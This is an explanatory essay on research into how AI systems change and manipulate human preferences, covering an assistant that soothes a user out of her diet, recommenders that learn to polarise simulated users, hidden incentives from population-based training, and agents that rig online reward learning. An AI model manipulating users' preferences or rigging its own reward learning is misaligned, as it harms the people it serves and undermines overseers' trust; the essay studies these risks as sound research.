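# Research on how AI systems change and manipulate human preferences

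## Why changeable human goals are a problem for AI alignment

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act according to what people want. One of its unsolved problems is that an AI system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health raised that satisfaction more than constantly encouraging good habits did, so the assistant soothes her. Alice gradually goes back to eating unhealthy food, stops feeling guilty about it, and ends up satisfied.

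By the end of the story, Alice is really satisfied and endorses what happened to her, but the Alice who made the request might well have found the outcome horrifying. If success means satisfying a person's goals, and the system can change those goals, then changing the person is one way to succeed, and sometimes the easiest.

This differs from the more familiar worry that a designer will write down the wrong goal. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) proposes to address that worry by building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what they do. But such a machine would also be changing the person it was learning from. Russell lists among the open problems of his proposal that the machine might gradually mould someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He adds that human societies already have this problem, since culture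 and propaganda shape people to fit existing power structures.

### How these systems learn

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces the reward, and designers often intend it to stand for what a person wants. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning has worked well on backgammon and Go, where the reward depends on the board rather than on a person like Alice.

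The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

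A toy version of Alice's case, with made-up numbers, fits this format. Let there be two states, Alice worried and Alice at ease, and two actions, encourage and soothe. Encouraging a worried Alice earns 2 points a day and leaves her worried. Soothing her earns only 1 point on the first day, because she had asked for something else, but it puts her at ease, and from then on soothing her earns 5 points a day. Over ten days steady encouragement totals 20 points, while steady soothing totals 1 + 9 × 5 = 46. The best policy is to soothe. In the mathematics, the step from worried to at ease is a transition like any other, no different in kind from moving a piece on a board. Carroll and colleagues make the same point in general terms: the way a user's preferences evolve is just one part of the environment that a reward-maximising system has to model. (Their own formalism, the dynamic reward MDP,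 keeps the person's changing reward function separate from the rest of the state.)

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, such as the next video, song or news story. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how commercial recommenders work. They estimate a user's tastes from past behaviour, and many assume that people with similar histories like similar things. Platforms have largely given up on explicit ratings, which are worse at predicting the behaviour platforms want, such as clicks, purchases and more time on the site. Some recommenders optimise only for the next click, while others use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations.

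Chatbots learn from human opinion more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this arguably the most common approach to alignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a variant in which another AI system makes some or all of the choices, following rules that people wrote. Human judgement is still a critical component of every stage, from curating the data to auditing AI systems, according to *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK's AI Security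 Institute. The paper lists bias and sensitivity to context among the weaknesses of human judgement. Because of these weaknesses, an answer can sway the person judging it.

### Russell's warning about feeds

Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, gave the first well-known statement of the problem. Russell considered a social media algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown to them. He argued that the algorithm does better by changing what users want, so that their clicks are easier to predict, than by just showing them things they already like to click on. Predictable users are a reliable source of clicks, and he claimed that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. An algorithm that can change its users' views will therefore move some of them towards the extremes, even if nobody at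 the company intends it. Russell counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

The passage prompted a good deal of later work. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite it as the origin of their paper. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, express its idea as a technical claim, that recommenders trained to optimise over long horizons have direct incentives to manipulate users, including an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

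*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post by the user zdgroff, questioned whether feeds were already doing this in 2019. The post grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described. But making a person more predictable is hard, and the post suggests that anything algorithms at the time gained by it would be obscured by noise and by the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. The discussion also brought up Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, which at least suggest some planning beyond the immediate click, though it was unclear whether Facebook needed it.

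The doubt seems fair. Russell's argument about incentives is reasoning about an objective, so it can be sound even if the historical claim about fascism lacks support. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell wrote more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism, but he repeated the incentive claim without softening it.

### Beliefs, preferences and values

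A second objection in the forum post is that an algorithm may get many more clicks from someone without changing what they want. For example, it may introduce them to a YouTube channel they didn't know existed.

This objection relies on the difference between a belief, which represents how the world is, and a preference, which is a person's ranking of outcomes or actions at a given time. Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive states, which describe the world, from conative states, which aim to bring something about in it. A value is a more general and lasting standard by which a person judges outcomes, including their own preferences. For example, Alice may believe that fried food will make her condition worse, prefer soup to a burger tonight, and value her health above her convenience. If her doctor tells her that the salt in the soup is the bigger danger, she may come to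 prefer the burger without any change in her values. So an observer who sees only that Alice's preference changed cannot tell whether anything happened to her besides learning a fact.

People also have preferences about their preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences, and about how their preferences form. Alice's first request partly expressed such a preference. She foresaw that she would want junk food and asked the assistant to ignore that wish.

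Alice's later order for fast food may not reflect a change of mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers that operate at once and can conflict: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. It cites research on present bias, in which people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one as it comes within reach. A system that recorded only Alice's orders would collect the same data whether she had revised her goals or given in to temptation.

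### Influence, manipulation and the no-action baseline

Influence is any change, good or bad, that a system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences, values or behaviour. Persuasion is influence through communication, whether honest or dishonest. An assistant that argues with Alice about her diet is trying to persuade her, whereas a delivery app that lists burgers first can influence her without arguing for anything. Manipulation is illegitimate influence. Researchers disagree about what makes influence illegitimate, and the proposed criteria include the system's incentives, its intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm.

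"Preference shift" is a more neutral term for a change in what someone wants between two times, whatever its cause. Alice's preferences will shift over years as she ages and even within a single morning.

Saying that a system influenced someone requires an answer to the question Carroll and colleagues ask, "relative to what?" Their answer is how the person would have changed had the system done nothing, which is the no-action baseline. If Alice would have abandoned her diet by March without an assistant, then her eating burgers in March is a preference shift but not evidence of influence. If she keeps to the diet all year only because the assistant persuaded her to continue whenever she wavered, then the assistant influenced her a great deal, even though her preferences look the same in December as in January.

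Researchers have to estimate the baseline, because nobody can observe what Alice would have wanted without the assistant. It can also be unclear what doing nothing would mean. For a chatbot it might be silence, but for a feed it could be an empty page, a list with the newest items first, or a random selection, and each of these would affect users differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and argue that designers have more reason to be careful about influence when the baseline is especially hard to determine. A departure from the baseline also isn't necessarily bad, since tutoring programs and therapy chatbots are meant to change people in ways they would not have changed on their own.

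### Changeable goals and undetermined goals

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, calls human goals "under-determined and manipulable". These two claims often appear together, but they are distinct and cause different problems.

If goals are changeable, Alice can have definite preferences in January and different but equally definite ones in June. The problem is then deciding which to serve. Russell asks whether a machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time.

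A stronger claim is that goals are partly undetermined, meaning that on some matters a person has no definite preference until a question, a choice or a conversation produces one. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence for this from psychology and behavioural economics. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. The preferences they express also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want influences what they want.

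That conclusion probably holds much more for some preferences than for others. Someone whose choice about surgery depends on how the question is worded may still have a completely settled dislike of pain. The finding about weak initial preferences suggests that we should expect the effect in choices that are unfamiliar or that a person has never thought through.

Human preferences are also hard to discover, but this is a separate problem, because it would remain even if a person's goals were completely fixed and definite. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from observed behaviour without making normative assumptions. In Russell's example, an observer who assumed that a blundering chess player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted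 to lose.

If Alice's goals are definite but changeable, a designer can at least tell an assistant to leave her preferences as they were, whether or not that is wise. But if Alice has never considered how many years of life she would give up to eat as she pleases, she has no preference to leave alone, and an assistant that helps her think about it helps form her answer. The no-action baseline would still be whatever she would have come to want without the assistant, but that may only reflect which friend or advertisement reached her first. Designers can't dismiss this openness as a defect. Russell points out that newborn infants lack the rich preferences of adults, so every adult must have acquired most of theirs.

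### The questions that researchers ask

The first question is whether an AI system is rewarded during training for influencing people. For a given reward function and model of the person, this is a mathematical question.

Whether a system actually influences its users is an empirical question, separate from whether it has an incentive to. A system with an incentive may lack the skill to act on it, or may never learn the strategy in training. A system can also change its users without any incentive. What a recommender shows people influences them regardless, as Carroll and colleagues observed in their 2022 paper, so a company that chooses a recommender is also implicitly choosing what states to induce in its users.

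Experiments can't settle which preferences should count. Two people could agree on every fact about Alice, including what she would have wanted without the assistant, and still disagree about whether it served her. They might also disagree about what would make its influence wrong, since teaching, therapy and honest advice change people too, and hardly anyone wants to forbid those.

The remaining question is whether engineers can build a system that avoids the wrong kind of influence and is still useful. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid this problem by leaving preference change out of their models, because most systems that people train and deploy will affect preferences whether or not anyone intends it. Refusing all influence is also a poor solution, because an assistant that did nothing would keep Alice exactly on the no-action baseline but would not give her the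 help she asked for.

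## How a training objective can reward changing the user

A company can end up with a feed that changes its users even though nobody there wanted one. Training will favour this outcome when the system's actions affect what users prefer, those preferences affect the reward, and the learning process can detect this link.

Feeds probably affect preferences at least sometimes, and repetition alone may be enough to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) cite research in which people found a fake news story more accurate if they had already seen it, and presume that seeing a story also makes people more interested in similar ones.

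When the reward counts clicks, it depends on users' preferences, because people click on what they like. Rewarding accurate predictions has a similar but less obvious effect. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a platform can reduce prediction error by pushing people's behaviour towards the prediction, whereas statisticians usually treat behaviour as fixed and improve the prediction. They imagine a stress-reduction app that buys predictions of its users' mental health risk from a platform. The app's maker wants to help the high-risk users, but the platform's predictions would look more accurate if those users got worse. Shmueli and Tafti work out what would follow if a platform changed behaviour in this way, but offer no new evidence that platforms do.

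Whether a training process can reward a recommender for changing the user depends on how it assigns credit. A process that judges each recommendation only by whether the user clicks on it gives no credit for making other clicks more likely next week, but one that adds up a month of clicks does. Companies have ordinary reasons to train for longer-term results. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a way to move recommenders from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, warns that training for immediate results can make a feed repetitive and narrow.

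### An example with clicks

Suppose a feed can show neutral or provocative items and earns one point per click. A user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.5 and on provocative ones with probability 0.3. But after seeing two provocative items, the user acquires a taste for them and clicks on them with probability 0.8.

Over H recommendations, a feed that shows only neutral items averages 0.5H clicks. A feed that shows only provocative items averages 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8(H − 2), or 0.8H − 1.0. With three recommendations, the neutral feed leads by 1.5 to 1.4. With four, the provocative feed leads by 2.2 to 2.0, and with thirty, by 23 to 15. From H = 4 onwards, every best policy changes the user's preferences, and an objective with that property has an influence incentive. The reward function gives one point for each click and has no term for provocation.

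The incentive disappears if any of the three conditions is removed. If provocative items had no effect on the user's taste, they would earn 0.3H, which is always less than the 0.5H from neutral items. The same would be true if the feed earned points only for clicks that the unchanged user would have made. A learning process that optimized only for the next click would also show neutral items, because they earn 0.5 rather than 0.3.

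This last safeguard can fail because recommenders often try out items at random to discover what works. Two random provocative items would give this user the new taste, and from then on even a feed optimized only for the next click would do better by showing provocative items. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that, in general, removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, so it can still happen incidentally. They add that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from one with an incentive to preserve them, and often better, since good arguments and evidence should be able to change someone's mind.

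### Causal influence diagrams

Designers of a real feed don't know the numbers in advance, but they may know roughly what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much they can infer from that alone.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Squares usually stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, unless Y is a decision, in which case it means that the system can observe X when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

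In the diagram of a feed, the system chooses which posts to show based on a model of the user's original opinions, and its reward is clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because what the user clicks on depends on what is there. Another runs from the posts to the user's influenced opinions, which are their opinions after seeing the posts, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks. The posts therefore affect the reward both directly and through their influence on the user's opinions.

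Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to capture that indirect route. Informally, a system has one on a variable X if it matters to the reward that the system can influence X. Formally, there is such an incentive if, for every best policy π*,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some alternative decision d. Here U is the total reward under π*, and pa is what the system observes before deciding. The term U_{X_d} is the reward in a hypothetical case where X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while the decision affects everything else as it actually does.

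In the click example, X is the user's taste, and the whole sequence of recommendations counts as one decision. With ten recommendations, the best policy is to show only provocative items, which yields 7 expected clicks. If the feed still showed only provocative items but the user's taste stayed as it would have been on a neutral feed, the expected total would be 10 × 0.3 = 3 clicks. Because the two totals differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste.

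With three recommendations, the best policy is to show only neutral items, which yields 1.5 clicks. If the user instead had the taste that provocative items would have produced, but still averaged 0.5 clicks per neutral item, this policy would also yield 1.5 clicks. The objective would then give no incentive to change the user's taste.

The diagram is identical in both cases, so a diagram can't tell us whether the incentive exists for a particular set of numbers. It can tell us whether the incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision, through X, to a reward. (Choosing a policy for a whole Markov decision process counts as a single decision.)

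The incentive requires a path from the decision through X to a reward. If no path leads from the decision to X, the system can't affect X, and if no path leads from X to a reward, changing X doesn't affect the reward. To prove that any diagram with such a path can produce the incentive, it is enough to construct one case for each diagram. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. The reward then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and forcing X to the value it would have had under a choice of 0 removes the reward.

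In the feed's diagram, a path from posts to clicks runs through the user's influenced opinions but not their original ones, since no post can change what someone thought before seeing it. Requiring such a path improves on an earlier definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which was based on whether a system would gain from setting a variable to any value at will. Carey and colleagues object that, under the earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about.

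The theorem is most useful when there is no path, because the incentive is then impossible whatever the numerical values. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that when there is a path, the theorem does not estimate how strong the incentive might be, and that designers must already know the causal relationships. The definition of an instrumental control incentive also excludes side effects. If every best policy changed users' opinions but those opinions did not affect the reward, there would be no instrumental control incentive on them.

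The definition also doesn't require that the system intend to change anyone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

The criterion also suggests changing what the system is rewarded for, since a designer can hardly stop posts from affecting opinions, as Carey and colleagues admit. Both papers propose rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This idea is related to later work on path-specific objectives and to the penalties on preference shift that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2021.

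### Hidden incentives in short-sighted learners

A long horizon creates the incentive in the click example, so one precaution is to train the system only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail when a second training process runs on top of the first.

Krueger and colleagues use the name auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A feed's inputs are its users, so the shift could mean that users acquire new interests, or that users who are hard to predict stop using the site. Both make prediction easier. The researchers don't regard every such shift as bad, since a collision alarm that works well also changes the data it receives by preventing collisions.

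An incentive for a behaviour is present, in their terms, if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would still not learn the behaviour at more than chance levels, and revealed if such a learner would. There is always an incentive to fit a model to the test data, for example, but researchers hide it by keeping the test data out of training. A learner can also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

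The second process in most of their experiments was population-based training, which tunes learning algorithms automatically. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's training is the inner loop, and the selection among learners is the outer loop.

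Krueger and colleagues tested this on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point on the current turn and raises it by one point on the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per turn, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the inner loop counted only the current turn's reward, so it should have learned to defect, which was the desired result in this test. Cooperating is like showing the first two provocative items in the click example, because both give a worse result now but lead to a more rewarding situation later.

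Learners without an outer loop passed the test almost every time. With population-based training and a large population, they often cooperated, although the inner loop still optimised only immediate reward. The outer loop compared learners by their reward on the last turn of each interval, which gave an advantage to learners that had cooperated on the turn before. Selection could therefore favour cooperation even though no individual learner had a reason to cooperate. Larger populations and shorter intervals produced more cooperation.

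Some learners cooperated even when selection took place after every turn, which left no period longer than one turn to optimise over. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was also exploiting a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous turn too and is collecting the bonus for it. They found some support for this in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. With no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, it still ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. However, this happened only from a particular artificial starting point, without which the learner always defected.

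In a second test, the learner took no actions and only predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next step and so easier to predict. Population-based training again led learners to make a worse prediction now so that later ones would be easier.

The same paper then simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a type of article at the top of the page always increased the user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw there. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would choose. In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster.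 After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

Krueger and colleagues emphasise that some of that drift would have occurred with any recommender, because they built it into the simulation. They compared the extra drift caused by equally accurate recommenders and found that population-based training caused more of it only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less below that. This fits the doubt that Russell's critics raised about the feeds of 2019, that a system has to be quite good before it can benefit from changing people.

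They also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This reduced the undesired behaviour in the two small tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, but it didn't help on the simulated news site.

Outer loops may be more common than population-based training. A company that runs several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is also selecting among learners, over a longer period than any of them was trained on. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case, and selecting among a handful of versions exerts much less pressure than selecting among hundreds. Still, a team could train every version only on the next click and end up favouring the one that changed its users most.

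### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023; preprint 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. They extended the causal diagram over time and separated what the system records from what the user is like.

Two students might click on the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. Their records would be identical, but they would respond differently to an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the user's interests, which the system never observes directly. A recommendation affects those interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. This path admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests under Everitt and colleagues' criterion.

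Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that when a system gets more reward by changing how the user responds, its reward function still works correctly and counts each click as one click. Because the user is part of the environment, they describe this as tampering with the transitions of the Markov decision process. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function, therefore do not apply here.

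Their definition of user tampering has two parts. Tampering is learnable if the system could raise its expected reward by influencing the user's interests. A system exploits tampering if its learned policy π differs in at least one situation from π′, the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In the click example with ten recommendations, π shows provocative items and π′ shows neutral ones, so the feed exploits user tampering.

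This definition has the advantage of not depending on what a recommender intends, but it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A feed that avoided provocative items because they would make its users lose interest in everything else would also differ from π′, and so would a language course that introduced words in an order that made students want to continue. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can train the same recommender on real people whose preferences it can't change.

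The simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on items from each source. For a strongly left-wing user, this started at 0.4 for left-wing items and 0.1 for centrist and right-wing items. Showing a left-wing or right-wing user an item from the opposing side made them more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender had data only on how many items from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, not on the rule or the click probabilities.

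The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, the recommender showed centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which now got more clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The centrist user's preferences didn't respond to recommendations, so the recommender showed items that matched them. The same three phases appeared with new users who were not part of the training.

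Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The rule earned a similar number of clicks. They take this as grounds for more concern, since the recommender consistently learned to polarise people when a safer policy would have earned almost as many clicks. That seems right, though the simple rule polarised users a little too, because ten random recommendations will include some from the opposing side. Training therefore produced a recommender that polarised users on purpose, even though this had only a small advantage over polarising them by accident.

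*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on this work, considers deliberate manipulation of users. Sparr trained recommenders on simulated users, with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, to show that it is feasible, but does not claim that it is happening now.

### Invented users and real feeds

The obvious objection is that researchers invented all of these users. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave theirs a weakness, and the recommender found it.

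The result in the click example depends heavily on such choices. If the user acquires the new taste after k provocative items instead of two, showing them increases total clicks only when H is greater than 5k/3. For 20 items that means at least 34 recommendations, and for 200 items at least 334. If 20 items raise the click rate only to 0.55, the feed needs more than 100 recommendations to gain clicks overall, and if the rate never rises above 0.5, provoking the user never increases total clicks. Real people also have friends, moods and other sources of news, which make a slow gain harder to detect.

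Kasirzadeh and Evans agree that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified, but reply that they wanted to find out whether a standard algorithm would exploit such an effect if it existed, which doesn't require the effect to be realistic in detail. I would go further, because a deployed feed learns from real people and could find whatever weaknesses they have, including ones that no researcher thought to simulate.

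The simulations therefore support the claim that if people respond to a feed in an exploitable way, ordinary training can learn to exploit that response. They do not estimate how often or how strongly people respond that way, and they are not evidence that any deployed feed has learned to polarise its users.

For a long time, many real feeds probably did not optimize for long-term results. *RecoMind* describes moving an industrial recommender from supervised learning to reinforcement learning as costly and risky, though it notes growing interest in doing so. But a feed can reward long-term results without a full switch to reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service to increase long-term engagement and retention. One of them credits recommendations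 when people start using the site for things beyond their established interests. That comes close to rewarding a change in the user directly, though users may welcome the change, or the recommendations may only bring out an interest they already had. The rewards improved engagement and retention in Pinterest's tests, but that could happen whether users' interests changed or not.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart even with an experiment on real users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines what happens after a feed temporarily shows people more of one category of content. If the feed had rarely shown them that category, it had little data on whether they liked it. The system uses data from the temporary change to update its recommendations, and engagement can stay higher afterwards because the feed now matches tastes that people already had.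 In the click example, an observer who saw only a lasting rise in clicks on provocative items could not tell whether the feed had changed the user's tastes or was now better matched to existing ones.

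## Learning a person's goals while influencing that person

When a feed is rewarded for clicks, its designers have chosen its score in advance. Russell proposed machines that instead learn what people want from their behaviour. Such a machine needs a way to infer goals from behaviour that it may itself have caused.

### Behaviour fits many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how much an observer could infer without that assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner", which stands for whatever turns goals into actions, including the person's skills and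 biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose Alice orders a burger every evening. Four different accounts of her preferences predict the same orders. She may want burgers and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate burgers and reliably choose whatever she likes least. She may have no preferences and order burgers out of habit. Or she may want to be healthy but give in whenever she is hungry.

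Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to let p return π whatever reward function it receives. More data would not help, because they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute π from p and R, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The first three accounts of Alice add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth needs extra information to specify when Alice gives in to temptation and how strong it is. A preference for simplicity would therefore count against the account that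 most people would find reasonable.

The paper argues for this last step but doesn't prove it, and labels it a conjecture. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. A related result doesn't need the conjecture and is probably more damaging. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair in which the person has exactly the opposite goals and pursues them backwards. Reversing both signs makes the program only slightly longer, so an observer relying on simplicity can't even determine whether Alice likes or hates what she orders.

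An observer therefore has to add normative assumptions, the paper's term for assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the backwards Alice, but it treats systematic mistakes as preferences. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) gives the example of a smoker who is trying and failing to quit. A model built on this assumption might infer that the smoker prefers smoking. Researchers can also model a particular bias, such as the pull of immediate rewards, and estimate it together with the person's preferences, which would help with Alice if her problem is temptation.

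A third approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, a poker player calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. An observer who could see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. To do this with a human brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represented what.

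People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and hope that a small set of these would be enough for a machine to make similar judgements.

### Overriding a person's goals

The same ambiguity affects what a system should conclude after it has changed someone. Suppose an assistant influences Alice until she happily orders burgers. Her behaviour could mean that she now wants burgers and chooses well, in which case the assistant has done well. It could also mean that she still wants to be healthy and the assistant has overridden her.

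In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose using regret, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best one available, to identify overriding. An action overrides a person's reward function R if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret according to R. To use this definition, an observer must already have settled on R. The definition also has no natural zero point, so an assistant that fails to make an irrational person perfectly rational counts as overriding them too.

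Being unsure about R doesn't stop a system from overriding someone either. Let ε be the probability the system assigns to the view that any goal it instils becomes the person's real goal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that leaving Alice alone is worth 10. Replacing her goal with one that is very easy to satisfy would be worth 100 if the new goal counts and 9.5 if only the old one does. With ε = 0.01, the expected value of replacing it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4. This is more than 10, so the system replaces her goal even though it is 99 percent sure that the new one doesn't count.

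### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

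A history h is everything the agent has done and observed. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after each complete history. Because h includes the agent's actions, those actions can affect what the agent learns.

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that

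P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where ξ is the agent's initial belief about which environment it is in.

A weaker condition is that the agent can't push the result in any direction on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from every point h′ in the interaction, the expected value

Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

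is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

Whether the child's learning process is uninfluenceable or riggable depends on what the child believes about its parents. If it knows that they agree on a career but doesn't know which one, asking either parent will reveal the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

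An intermediate case is a child who thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "banker", so its choice of parent can't change the expected answer and the process is unriggable. The process is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the result depends on which parent the child asks. No fact about that world alone determines the right career.

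Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but this last case shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. This substitute can assign strange reward functions. In the parents example, it assigns 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D to a world in which both parents say banker, where R_B rewards banking and R_D rewards medicine.

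Being unriggable therefore doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for white winning and for black winning. The two rewards are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

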